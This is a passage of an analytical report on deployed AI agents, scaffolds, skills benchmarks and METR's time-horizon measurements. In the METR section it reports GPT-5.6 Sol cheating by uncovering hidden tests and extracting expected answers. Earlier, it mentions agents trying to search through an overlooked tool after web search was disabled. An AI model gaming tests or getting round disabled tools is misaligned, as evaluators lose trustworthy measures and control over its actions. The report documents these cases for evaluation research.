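Some companies may have tested their agents and kept the results private, or shared them only with customers. The researchers read documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed safety information in other languages.

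The index's counts of approval rules and autonomy levels also describe an earlier set of products. Since its cutoff, OpenAI has released ChatGPT Work and dots, and Anthropic has made automated review the default in Claude Code.

### What companies allowed their agents to do

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents how they had set them up. Many of the systems had a single job. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results cover 86 surveyed systems that were already in use or in a pilot, and the 20 interview cases.

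Of the 60 of these agents with data available, 68 percent ran for about ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 47 percent ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the main order of the work in advance. For example, one system that handles insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model chooses how to carry out each stage but can't change the sequence, so the system is a workflow with an agent inside each stage.

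The teams mostly cited reliability as their reason. They often had no quick way to tell whether an agent had done its job correctly. The insurance team might learn of a mistake only when a claim lost money or a patient's approval was late. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test tasks with known answers, and many relied on experts to check the output.

Code written by an agent is easier to check because a program can compile and test it. The only interviewed team that let its agent explore without a fixed plan used it to move code to a new version of a data-processing system. The agent worked in a sandbox, and its changes had to pass automatic tests before they reached live software. This suggests that companies give agents more freedom where mistakes are easy to find and undo, which would help explain why coding agents became so autonomous so early.

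Other teams limited what their agents could do. Six gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents diagnoses faults in a company's computer systems and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but the agent could still get around the limits when its tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Interviewed teams also found that a new model could break an agent whose instructions and tests suited the old one, so some kept the old model running alongside the new one. Breeze customers can't do this because HubSpot's software selects the model automatically.

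When Pan and colleagues added prototypes and research systems to the sample, they found more agents that ran for tens of steps or had no set limit. They think teams experiment with more autonomy and then reduce it before deployment. However, their survey compared different systems at one time, so agents designed for long runs may just reach deployment less often. In interviews, teams described their limits as deliberate, which supports the first explanation.

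These results are consistent with the high autonomy levels in the Index, because Staufer and colleagues recorded what a platform could do, whereas Pan and colleagues asked what teams had chosen. An agent can also be highly autonomous in a short run. If it changes one record overnight without asking anyone, it is operating at L5 even though it takes only a step or two.

With 60 answers, chance alone could move the 68 percent figure by about 12 points in either direction. Pan and colleagues recruited people largely through their own professional networks and through events about agents, and respondents decided for themselves whether their systems counted as agents. The researchers warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

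The study also provides only weak evidence that agents work better than the alternatives. Only 39 percent of survey respondents with deployed systems said they had compared their agent with existing software or human work. Interviewed teams said their agents were ten times as fast as people, but speed doesn't show how many mistakes the agents made. A sample of deployed systems would also leave out most teams that had abandoned their agents.

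### More large firms use agents, but few can point to higher earnings

*The state of AI in 2026*, a more recent survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, covers adoption by companies in general. They surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. They defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, and "scaling" as going beyond experiments and pilots.

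| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling agents, firms with at least $1 billion in revenue | 27% | 40% |
| Scaling agents, smaller firms | about 22% | 22% |
| Any positive effect of AI on the firm's earnings | about 37% | 37% |

Larger firms may have more repetitive work to give agents and more staff to connect them to old software, but the survey didn't test these explanations. Forty-seven percent of respondents said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the business, compared with about 20 percent for agents and a similar share for coding agents.

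The earnings figure covers the effect of all AI on earnings before interest and tax, so it can't show whether agents make money, especially when so many more firms are scaling chatbots than agents. The share of firms with any effect also can't show whether the effect grew within those firms. There is little sign that it did, since the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of earnings to AI and called its value significant also stayed at about 6 percent.

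Benefits to individual workers may not increase their company's earnings. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but a clerk who finishes her invoices an hour early doesn't raise earnings unless the company uses that hour for something valuable or cuts its costs. Agents also cost money to run, and one respondent in five said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

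The 92 respondents in the most successful group were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. Agents may have contributed to their success, but these firms also spent more on AI, and nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned their processes, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey's survey can't separate the effect of agents from that of the other changes. McKinsey also sells advice on this kind of redesign.

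## General agents tested on specialists' tasks

Company surveys can't show whether a specialised agent does a job better than a general one, because companies that choose different agents also differ in other ways. A direct test would give both agents the same tasks, but researchers have rarely done this. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reviews agents that look for security weaknesses by attacking computer systems with the owner's permission. Agents built for particular kinds of attack succeed on 60 to 96 percent of tasks in tests tailored to those attacks. More general agents succeed on 74 to 92 percent of tasks in purpose-built tests, but on only 15 to 24 percent in AutoPenBench, a shared test. Much of the gap between the specialised agents' scores and the general agents' AutoPenBench scores may therefore come from the choice of test.

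### How much depends on the model, and how much on the scaffold

Two agents that take the same test may differ in both model and scaffold. In *General Agent Evaluation* (2026), Bandel and colleagues at IBM try to separate the effects of the two. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, describes a version of this evaluation that combines five scaffolds with five models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Bandel and colleagues connected each agent's original software to the benchmarks through wrappers that follow a common protocol. The wrappers let an agent receive tasks and act in an unfamiliar environment, but nobody adapted the agent's way of solving tasks to each benchmark.

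Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of scaffold, though the scaffold still made a considerable difference to a given model's results. One recurring failure was agents stopping before they had finished.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar pattern. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. Such ratios depend on which models and scaffolds are tested, since adding one very weak model would widen the gap between models.

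An average can also hide a large scaffold effect. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, describes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between repeated runs.

The interaction measures whether a scaffold suits some models better than others. In this invented example, it accounts for everything the scaffold does:

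| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both scaffolds average 50, so the scaffold effect is zero. But choosing X adds 10 points with Model A and loses 10 with Model B, so a company that has already settled on a model should look at the results for that model.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 26.7 percentage points on the shop tasks in τ-bench, Sierra's customer-service test. The comparison used just 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and repeating a run could by itself change the result by about two.

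### When the agent sees every tool at once

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tests each of ten models in two settings that differ in what the model is given to work with. Its benchmark, General AgentBench, takes 496 tasks from seven existing tests of search, coding, reasoning and tool use.

In the domain-specific setting, an agent receives only the tools for the kind of task it faces, such as a browser for a search question. In the general setting, it receives a single list of the tools from every test and a combined set of instructions. The agent then has to work out what kind of task it has and which tools are relevant. If it calls a coding tool during a search task, the tool still runs, even if the result is useless.

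| Model | Domain tools only | All tools | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −9.5% |

These changes are relative to the first score, so GPT-5's fall of 22.7 percent is a fall of 13.8 points. Across all ten models, the average drop ranged from 7 to 31 percent. The drop reported for Sonnet 4.5 seems too high. Its published average is 48.4, but the method that reproduces nearly all the other averages gives about 45 in both settings when applied to its seven test scores, which would mean that Sonnet 4.5 lost almost nothing.

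The longer list of tools sometimes helped. Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts, rose from 16.2 to 23.1. In one search task, an agent with only web search took six turns to find a suitable AI model and found little information about it. An agent with the full list used a tool for searching Hugging Face, a large catalogue of AI models, and got the details directly. A specialised agent can't do this if its developer didn't include the tool.

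These results need not conflict with the IBM study, where the model mattered more than the software around it. Bandel and colleagues tested whether agents could move to a new environment without being rebuilt, while Li and colleagues tested how agents perform when they have the tools of every environment available at once. A general agent could do well in the first test and badly in the second.

The second test is closer to a product like ChatGPT Work, in which Willison counted 223 tools. A developer can make this easier by first selecting a shorter list of tools for each request, which Bandel and colleagues also tried. The drop in General AgentBench is therefore partly a result of showing the model every tool, which a general agent doesn't have to do.

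All ten models are also old by the standards of late 2026. *OmniaBench* (2026), from teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, tests newer models in simulated environments that cover 90 broad domains and average about 65 tools each. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 58.5 percent overall and GPT-5.6 Sol 57.1. The tasks are still hard for current models, but the benchmark has no domain-specific setting for comparison, so these scores can't show whether the drop has shrunk.

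### Does a specialised scaffold still help a strong model?

Stronger models may need less help from a scaffold, and the history of automated software repair gives some support for this. SWE-bench measures how well systems fix real faults in open-source Python programs, using tests to check each repair. In 2024, many developers were building agents for it, but *Agentless*, by Xia, Deng and colleagues at the University of Illinois, used a fixed workflow. The model narrowed the search from files to particular lines and wrote several possible repairs, and the workflow's code then ran tests to help select one. It fixed 32 percent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70, and no open-source agent at the time did better.

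Later agents overtook it with very simple scaffolds. mini-SWE-agent, released in 2025 by the team behind the 2024 agent SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it fixed about 65 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The earlier percentage came from a different set of tasks, so the two aren't directly comparable, but most of the improvement probably came from the model. The fixed order had helped weaker models that tended to make mistakes when they planned their own work.

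Rodionov tested the same idea with newer models in September and October 2026. His general agent consisted of OpenAI's Codex, a folder to work in and a short script that prompts Codex to continue if it stops early. He used it without changes on mazes, command-line tasks and ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover.

He also had an agent specialised for these games. It sorted its observations by level and attempt, and it had to keep a written account of how the game worked. A script restarted the game after each defeat. None of this gave it extra information about the rules, and the general agent could have organised its own work in the same way. An intermediate version added only the scripted restarts to the general agent. Scores reflect how many levels the agent completes and how few actions it needs:

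| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | With scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

The specialised agent won every time, but its lead fell from about 18 points to 7. Some narrowing was inevitable because scores can't rise above 100. A newer model raised scores more than the specialised scaffold did. At extra-high effort, switching the general agent from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol added 25 points, while keeping GPT-5.5 and switching to the specialised agent added 19.

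Scripted restarts alone closed 34 to 60 percent of the gap, even though the general agent's instructions already explained when to restart. As with Salesforce's bank transfers, the step was more reliable in code than in written instructions.

The specialised agent also used more computation. Rodionov estimated that it cost 46 percent more than the general agent with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, and four and a half times as much with GPT-5.5 at high effort. He can't tell how much of its advantage came from better organisation and how much from extra reasoning.

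General agents can also improve without specialising. The table shows a version that Rodionov told to stop and report when it was unsure. Nobody answered these reports. The script sent only a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on. This change raised the average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points in the puzzle games. It also helped in seven of eight maze comparisons, although Rodionov had developed it only on the puzzle games. On the command-line tasks, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3.

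### When general agents score zero

*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) found a much larger gap when it compared four specialised agents with general baselines on five main tasks. Three of the baselines answered factual questions perfectly, but every baseline scored zero on replacing out-of-stock products, writing code for particular software interfaces, shopping online and planning trips. The specialised agents scored between 66.7 and 100 percent on these four tasks.

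The two groups did not have the same information. The shop agent had rules for choosing substitutes, the travel agent had a method for satisfying several constraints at once, and the coding agent could look up documentation. Madiraju and Madiraju attribute the baselines' failures partly to their lack of product catalogues, interface details and travel constraints. The experiment shows that domain information helps, but not that an agent must be specialised to use it.

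The baselines also represented general agents poorly. One chose actions at random, and another used chain-of-thought, which prompts a model to reason step by step. Madiraju and Madiraju don't name the model the baselines used. The baselines all scored exactly zero despite their different methods, so they may also have had trouble with the test's interface. The specialised shop agent typically finished in 142 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a large language model to reply, so ordinary code may have handled most of the task.

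The samples are too small to support precise claims. With three repetitions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the shop agent runs from 0 to 100 percent. The travel agent's result is 100 percent in the paper's abstract but 83.3 percent in its results table. For factual questions, the agent in the "specialised" column is ReAct, one of the general baselines.

### General agents and specialist methods in science

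Scientific papers often report a measured result for a specialised method, which gives general agents a target. *NatureBench* (2026) tested whether ten coding agents could match the best published results from papers in Nature-family journals. The typical success rate was 60.0 percent in relational reasoning, 37.5 percent in protein biology and 17.9 percent in biomedical modelling. The order of difficulty was much the same for all ten agents, so switching agents would probably not make the hardest fields easy.

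In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), agents chose training data for other AI models. On one benchmark, Claude Code clearly beat the best existing method. It could refine its choice over ten rounds in each session, whereas the existing method followed a set rule, so the agent may have benefited from the extra attempts.

A general agent can also use a specialist model as a tool. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents four tasks: estimating the distance-related redshift of galaxies from images, finding regions of DNA that control genes, predicting how RNA folds, and answering astronomy questions. Each task had a published specialist model, which the agent had to find and operate by writing code. For the first three tasks, the researchers measured how far the agent improved on a general model working alone:

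gap closed = (agent's score − general model's score) / (specialist's score − general model's score).

In RNA folding, the general model alone scored 0, the specialist 0.735 and the agents 0.628 on average. The agents therefore closed about 85 percent of the gap between the general model and the specialist. Their average excludes the 38 percent of RNA runs that ended without an answer.

The researchers varied the model, the time limit, how the agent reasoned, the instructions to check its work, and how much information it received, from only the basic task to a full recipe for using the specialist. In the main experiments with three Qwen models, information had the largest effect on all three tasks. It also reduced cost and made agents better at predicting their own scores. But with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more.

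In the astronomy task, the general model alone answered 96.7 percent of the questions correctly, while the specialist, AstroSage, answered 67.1 percent. Agents used AstroSage in 99.8 percent of runs and averaged 68.5 percent, so choosing the specialist lowered their score by about 28 points. Three of the four information levels gave agents a reason to use AstroSage by naming it as the model for the task, but agents without that hint nearly always used it too.

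Stricter instructions to check their answers raised the share of runs in which agents compared their work with a reference only from 19 to 22 percent. Supplying a tool that scored the current answer roughly tripled this share, but did little to improve results on the astronomy questions, perhaps because agents never tried answering without AstroSage.

### Skills give a general agent domain knowledge

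If information matters this much, a general agent might gain many of a specialist's advantages from a good set of instructions. Skills are a way of supplying them. A skill is a folder that contains written instructions for a kind of task, and sometimes also scripts, templates or reference documents. An agent normally uses one as follows:

1. When a session starts, the scaffold gives the model the name and a short description of each installed skill.
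2. The model decides whether any of them applies to the task.
3. If it selects one, the scaffold loads the full instructions. The model can then open the other files or run the scripts when it needs them.

A skill for the bracket invoice might include instructions to compare the order with the warehouse receipt, search for an agreed price change, and ask the buyer before contacting the supplier. The agent would follow a specialist's procedure for that job and could use a different skill for the next one. But a skill doesn't limit the agent's action space, so an agent that could approve payments before reading the skill can still approve them afterwards.

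*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much skills help agents. The current version has 87 tasks in eight fields. Each task comes with skills that people wrote or selected for that kind of work, and the skills must not contain the answer to any particular task. The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold with and without skills, aiming for three attempts at each task.

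Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and all 18 combinations improved. The smallest gain was 4.1 points and the largest 25.7. Fields differed as well:

| Field | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 |
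| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 |

Models have probably learned more about programming than about specialised laboratory procedures, which may explain why skills add less in software engineering. In finance, two-thirds of attempts failed even when the agent had the right instructions.

Skills could make up for a weaker model. In the OpenHands scaffold, MiniMax M3 scored 53.0 percent with skills, slightly more than GPT-5.5 scored without them. The choice of scaffold also affected some scores. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.8 percent in Google's own scaffold and 52.8 percent in OpenHands, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same in OpenHands and Codex.

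Agents were poor at writing their own skills. When asked to write skills and then use them to solve the tasks, three agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did without skills. Sometimes an agent spent too much effort writing a skill or never found the one it had written, and some skills stated errors as fact.

The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what skills would do for a typical task. While building SkillsBench, the researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. A person had also already picked the relevant skills, whereas an agent in ordinary use must choose from a library in which most are irrelevant. Even so, *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that 13 tasks went worse with skills.

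Scores from different versions of SkillsBench are also hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 79 of the 86 tasks in an earlier set are among the current 87, and that some of those 79 have changed. SkillsBench compares general agents only with each other, so it can't show whether a general agent with a good skill would match an agent built for the job.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

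Dong and colleagues have designed a stricter test of skills. It will run every model in each of four scaffolds, with no skills, with hand-picked skills and with a whole library of them. They published the design in November 2026, before they had any results. One of the scaffolds comes from BraneMatrix, which employs one of the researchers, so the company has an interest in the outcome. Much of the design would also suit a comparison between general and specialised agents.

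When a general agent is compared with a specialised one, both should use the same model. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) proposes this for security testing, with an ordinary coding agent compared against a purpose-built one. If they perform equally well, the specialised design has contributed little. Ideally researchers would repeat the comparison with several models, since a scaffold may suit only some of them, but this soon becomes expensive. The design by Dong and colleagues has four scaffolds, eleven models, three skill settings, memory on or off, and three repetitions, so it requires 3,168 runs for only four tasks.

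The task should determine which tools an agent has. Dong and colleagues switch off any tool that only one scaffold offers. Otherwise, a scaffold with more built-in tools would seem to benefit less from skills because it needed them less. An extra tool could also distort a comparison between general and specialised agents. The specialised agent should also face tasks outside its developer's own test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if a scaffold appears on only one benchmark, statistical analysis can't separate its general effect from how well it suits that benchmark.

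Both agents need the same **information**, and the main problem with AgentSLABench was that they didn't have it. If the specialised agent contains the company's refund policy, the general agent should receive it too. Researchers also have to prevent either agent from finding the answers elsewhere or remembering them from an earlier attempt. Rodionov switched off web search, but in 15 of 8,424 runs agents tried to search through another tool he had overlooked. He discarded every block of results that contained such an attempt.

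A shared **budget** would limit the time, money and computation each agent can use. Researchers could also test both agents at several budgets, since the agent that does worse with five minutes may do better with an hour. They should also repeat each run, because in the experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54 percent of the variation in scores among serious attempts came from repeating the same configuration.

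**Tuning effort** is the hardest to equalise, and Dong and colleagues don't list it among the things they hold constant. The developer of a specialised agent may spend months correcting its mistakes on one kind of task, while the general agent gets a short prompt on the day of the test. Rodionov took his specialised agent from an earlier study of the same games and simplified it to make the general agent. A fairer test would give two teams the same number of working days and the same practice tasks, then score both agents on tasks neither team had seen.

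A company could give both teams a hundred old invoices with the matching orders, receipts and emails, and keep another hundred for the test. Both agents would have the same model, the same access to the records and the same written policy. The company would count wrong entries and unnecessary questions, and measure the cost of processing each invoice and the time people spent checking the work.

Holding all this constant would show whether the specialised design is better, but not which product to buy. A specialised agent may be attractive because its vendor has already chosen the tools, written the instructions and tested them on thousands of invoices. A buyer should therefore also compare the products as they are sold, and count the days its own staff would need to bring the general agent to the same standard.

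## METR's time horizons and how success falls as tasks get longer

Agent benchmarks usually report one average score, which hides how much task length matters. Matching the bracket invoice to its order may take an agent three tool calls, while settling the price with the supplier may take fifty. An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail most long tasks, because each step is another chance to go wrong.

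### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has to get every step of a task right, and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probabilities multiply, so it completes a task of n steps with probability p^n.

| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
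| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent lets it do tasks ten times as long with the same overall success rate, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

The formula is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and repair its mistakes. An agent with 99 percent accuracy that fixes nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm performs like one with 99.9 percent accuracy, and completes 90 percent of its hundred-step tasks. Mistakes are harder to repair in a ledger than in a program with tests, because a wrong account code looks much like a right one.

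One mistake may also make the next more likely. Suppose an agent does 100 runs of 100 steps each and makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 1 percent. If the mistakes are spread at random, about 63 runs will contain at least one. If they come in groups of ten, because one misread figure leads to nine further errors, they affect only ten runs. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more perfect runs than the formula predicts. But it also makes the mistakes harder to correct, since an agent that could have fixed one wrong figure may by then be treating ten wrong figures as evidence.

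In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arora and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect. To test whether models could carry out a long task when planning was not the difficulty, they supplied the plan and the knowledge needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At every turn, the instructions named some words, and the model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total.

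Small models that were nearly perfect on a single turn still went wrong much sooner than large ones. Accuracy per turn also fell as the run went on, so p was not constant. This was partly because models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers confirmed by planting wrong answers in the history. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before replying largely avoided it, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply. The task was artificial, and it had no tools whose results could reveal an error, as a failed test does for a coding agent.

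### How METR builds a time horizon

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so researchers need another measure of length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled person needs. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

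1. Researchers assemble tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks with much the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
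3. The agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the 50 percent time horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is four hours and β is 1, the 80 percent horizon is one hour. If β is 0.5, it is only 15 minutes. Two agents with the same 50 percent horizon can therefore differ a great deal in the length of task a company could sensibly give them.

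A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish such a task in under an hour. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, one of the original study's main authors lists this confusion among the common misreadings and adds that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

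### The values for 2026

The January suite gave these results, among others:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

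From these and other models, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. The evidence for the longest tasks is weak, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more.

In March, METR (2026) removed a term it had mistakenly included in its calculation. The term favoured flatter curves, which for strong models cross 50 percent at longer tasks. Removing it cut recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent, so the January values for the newest models in the table are probably a little high. With the corrected method, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes.

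Other reasonable choices would have changed that number more. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on those tasks. Opus 4.6 also failed some very easy tasks, which flattened its curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80 percent horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but its 50 percent horizon, the headline number, fell from 12 hours to 9 despite the better performance. This range is a good reason to read these horizons as rough magnitudes.

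In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The next difficulty was cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to uncover hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such runs:

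| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for a company that wants its work done within the rules, since a result that passes an automatic check when the job hasn't been done may cause more trouble than an obvious failure. That method could still understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried.

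METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

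### A constant failure rate, tested on Claude Opus 4.5

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's original results. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in the time a person would take. Success would then fall like the radioactivity of a decaying substance, with the 50 percent horizon as its half-life:

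chance of success = 0.5^(t / h).

This is the same p^n formula as before, with n now the number of minutes instead of the number of steps. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work in a row.

The model has no separate parameter for steepness, so the 50 percent horizon determines all the others. The 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)), the 90 percent horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a measured 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the data were.

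Claude Opus 4.5 fits a constant failure rate much less well. On the original suite, METR measured its 50 percent horizon at 289 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes. A constant failure rate predicts an 80 percent horizon of 0.322 × 289, or about 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value.

Ord had already suggested in a footnote how a gap like this could arise. Some tasks may be harder than others of the same length. Suppose 60 percent of tasks are forgiving, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40 percent are unforgiving, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Every task follows Ord's model exactly, and the mix is the same at every length:

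| Length of task | Forgiving tasks | Unforgiving tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 93% | 6% | 58% |
| 4 hours 46 minutes | 83% | under 1% | 50% |

These invented numbers almost reproduce the two horizons of Opus 4.5. Average success drops below 80 percent early because the agent fails many of the unforgiving tasks. Once it fails nearly all of them, the average falls slowly because almost any further drop has to come from the forgiving tasks.

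METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Sierra's customer-service tests showed a similar pattern over repeated attempts. A two-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to any particular two-hour task, which the agent may nearly always complete or nearly always fail.

Measurement problems probably account for part of the gap too. The original estimate of the 50 percent horizon had a confidence interval from 1 hour 50 minutes to about 21 hours. At the bottom of that interval, Ord's model would predict an 80 percent horizon of 35 minutes. The mistake that METR corrected in March had raised strong models' 50 percent horizons and lowered 80 percent horizons generally. Errors in the estimated task lengths also push the 80 percent values down.

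Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and also found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes falls within the two-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the success rate could change the horizon a lot.

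By February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change:

chance of success = e^(−(t / λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale and k sets how the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls. Hamilton's estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and all were significantly below 1. With a k of 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is about 15 percent of the 50 percent horizon, which would give Opus 4.5 an 80 percent horizon of about 44 minutes. That is closer to 27 minutes but still too high. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have a lower k than other agents, which would have explained the gap, but was puzzled to find that its estimated k was much the same.

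A falling rate might mean that agents really do become less likely to fail as they progress, perhaps because the riskiest decisions come early. It might also be a side effect of mixing easy and hard tasks, as in the example above. Researchers can't separate these explanations using only a record of whether each attempt passed. They would need to know when in each run the decisive mistake happened, and compare that timing across many attempts at the same task.

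Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short. Nobody knows how long a task current agents can handle on their own in jobs where one failure in a hundred is too many, such as paying suppliers.

### Long tasks with people still involved

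OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of its agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026). The agents METR tests get no such help, so their successes are not comparable with those OpenAI reported.

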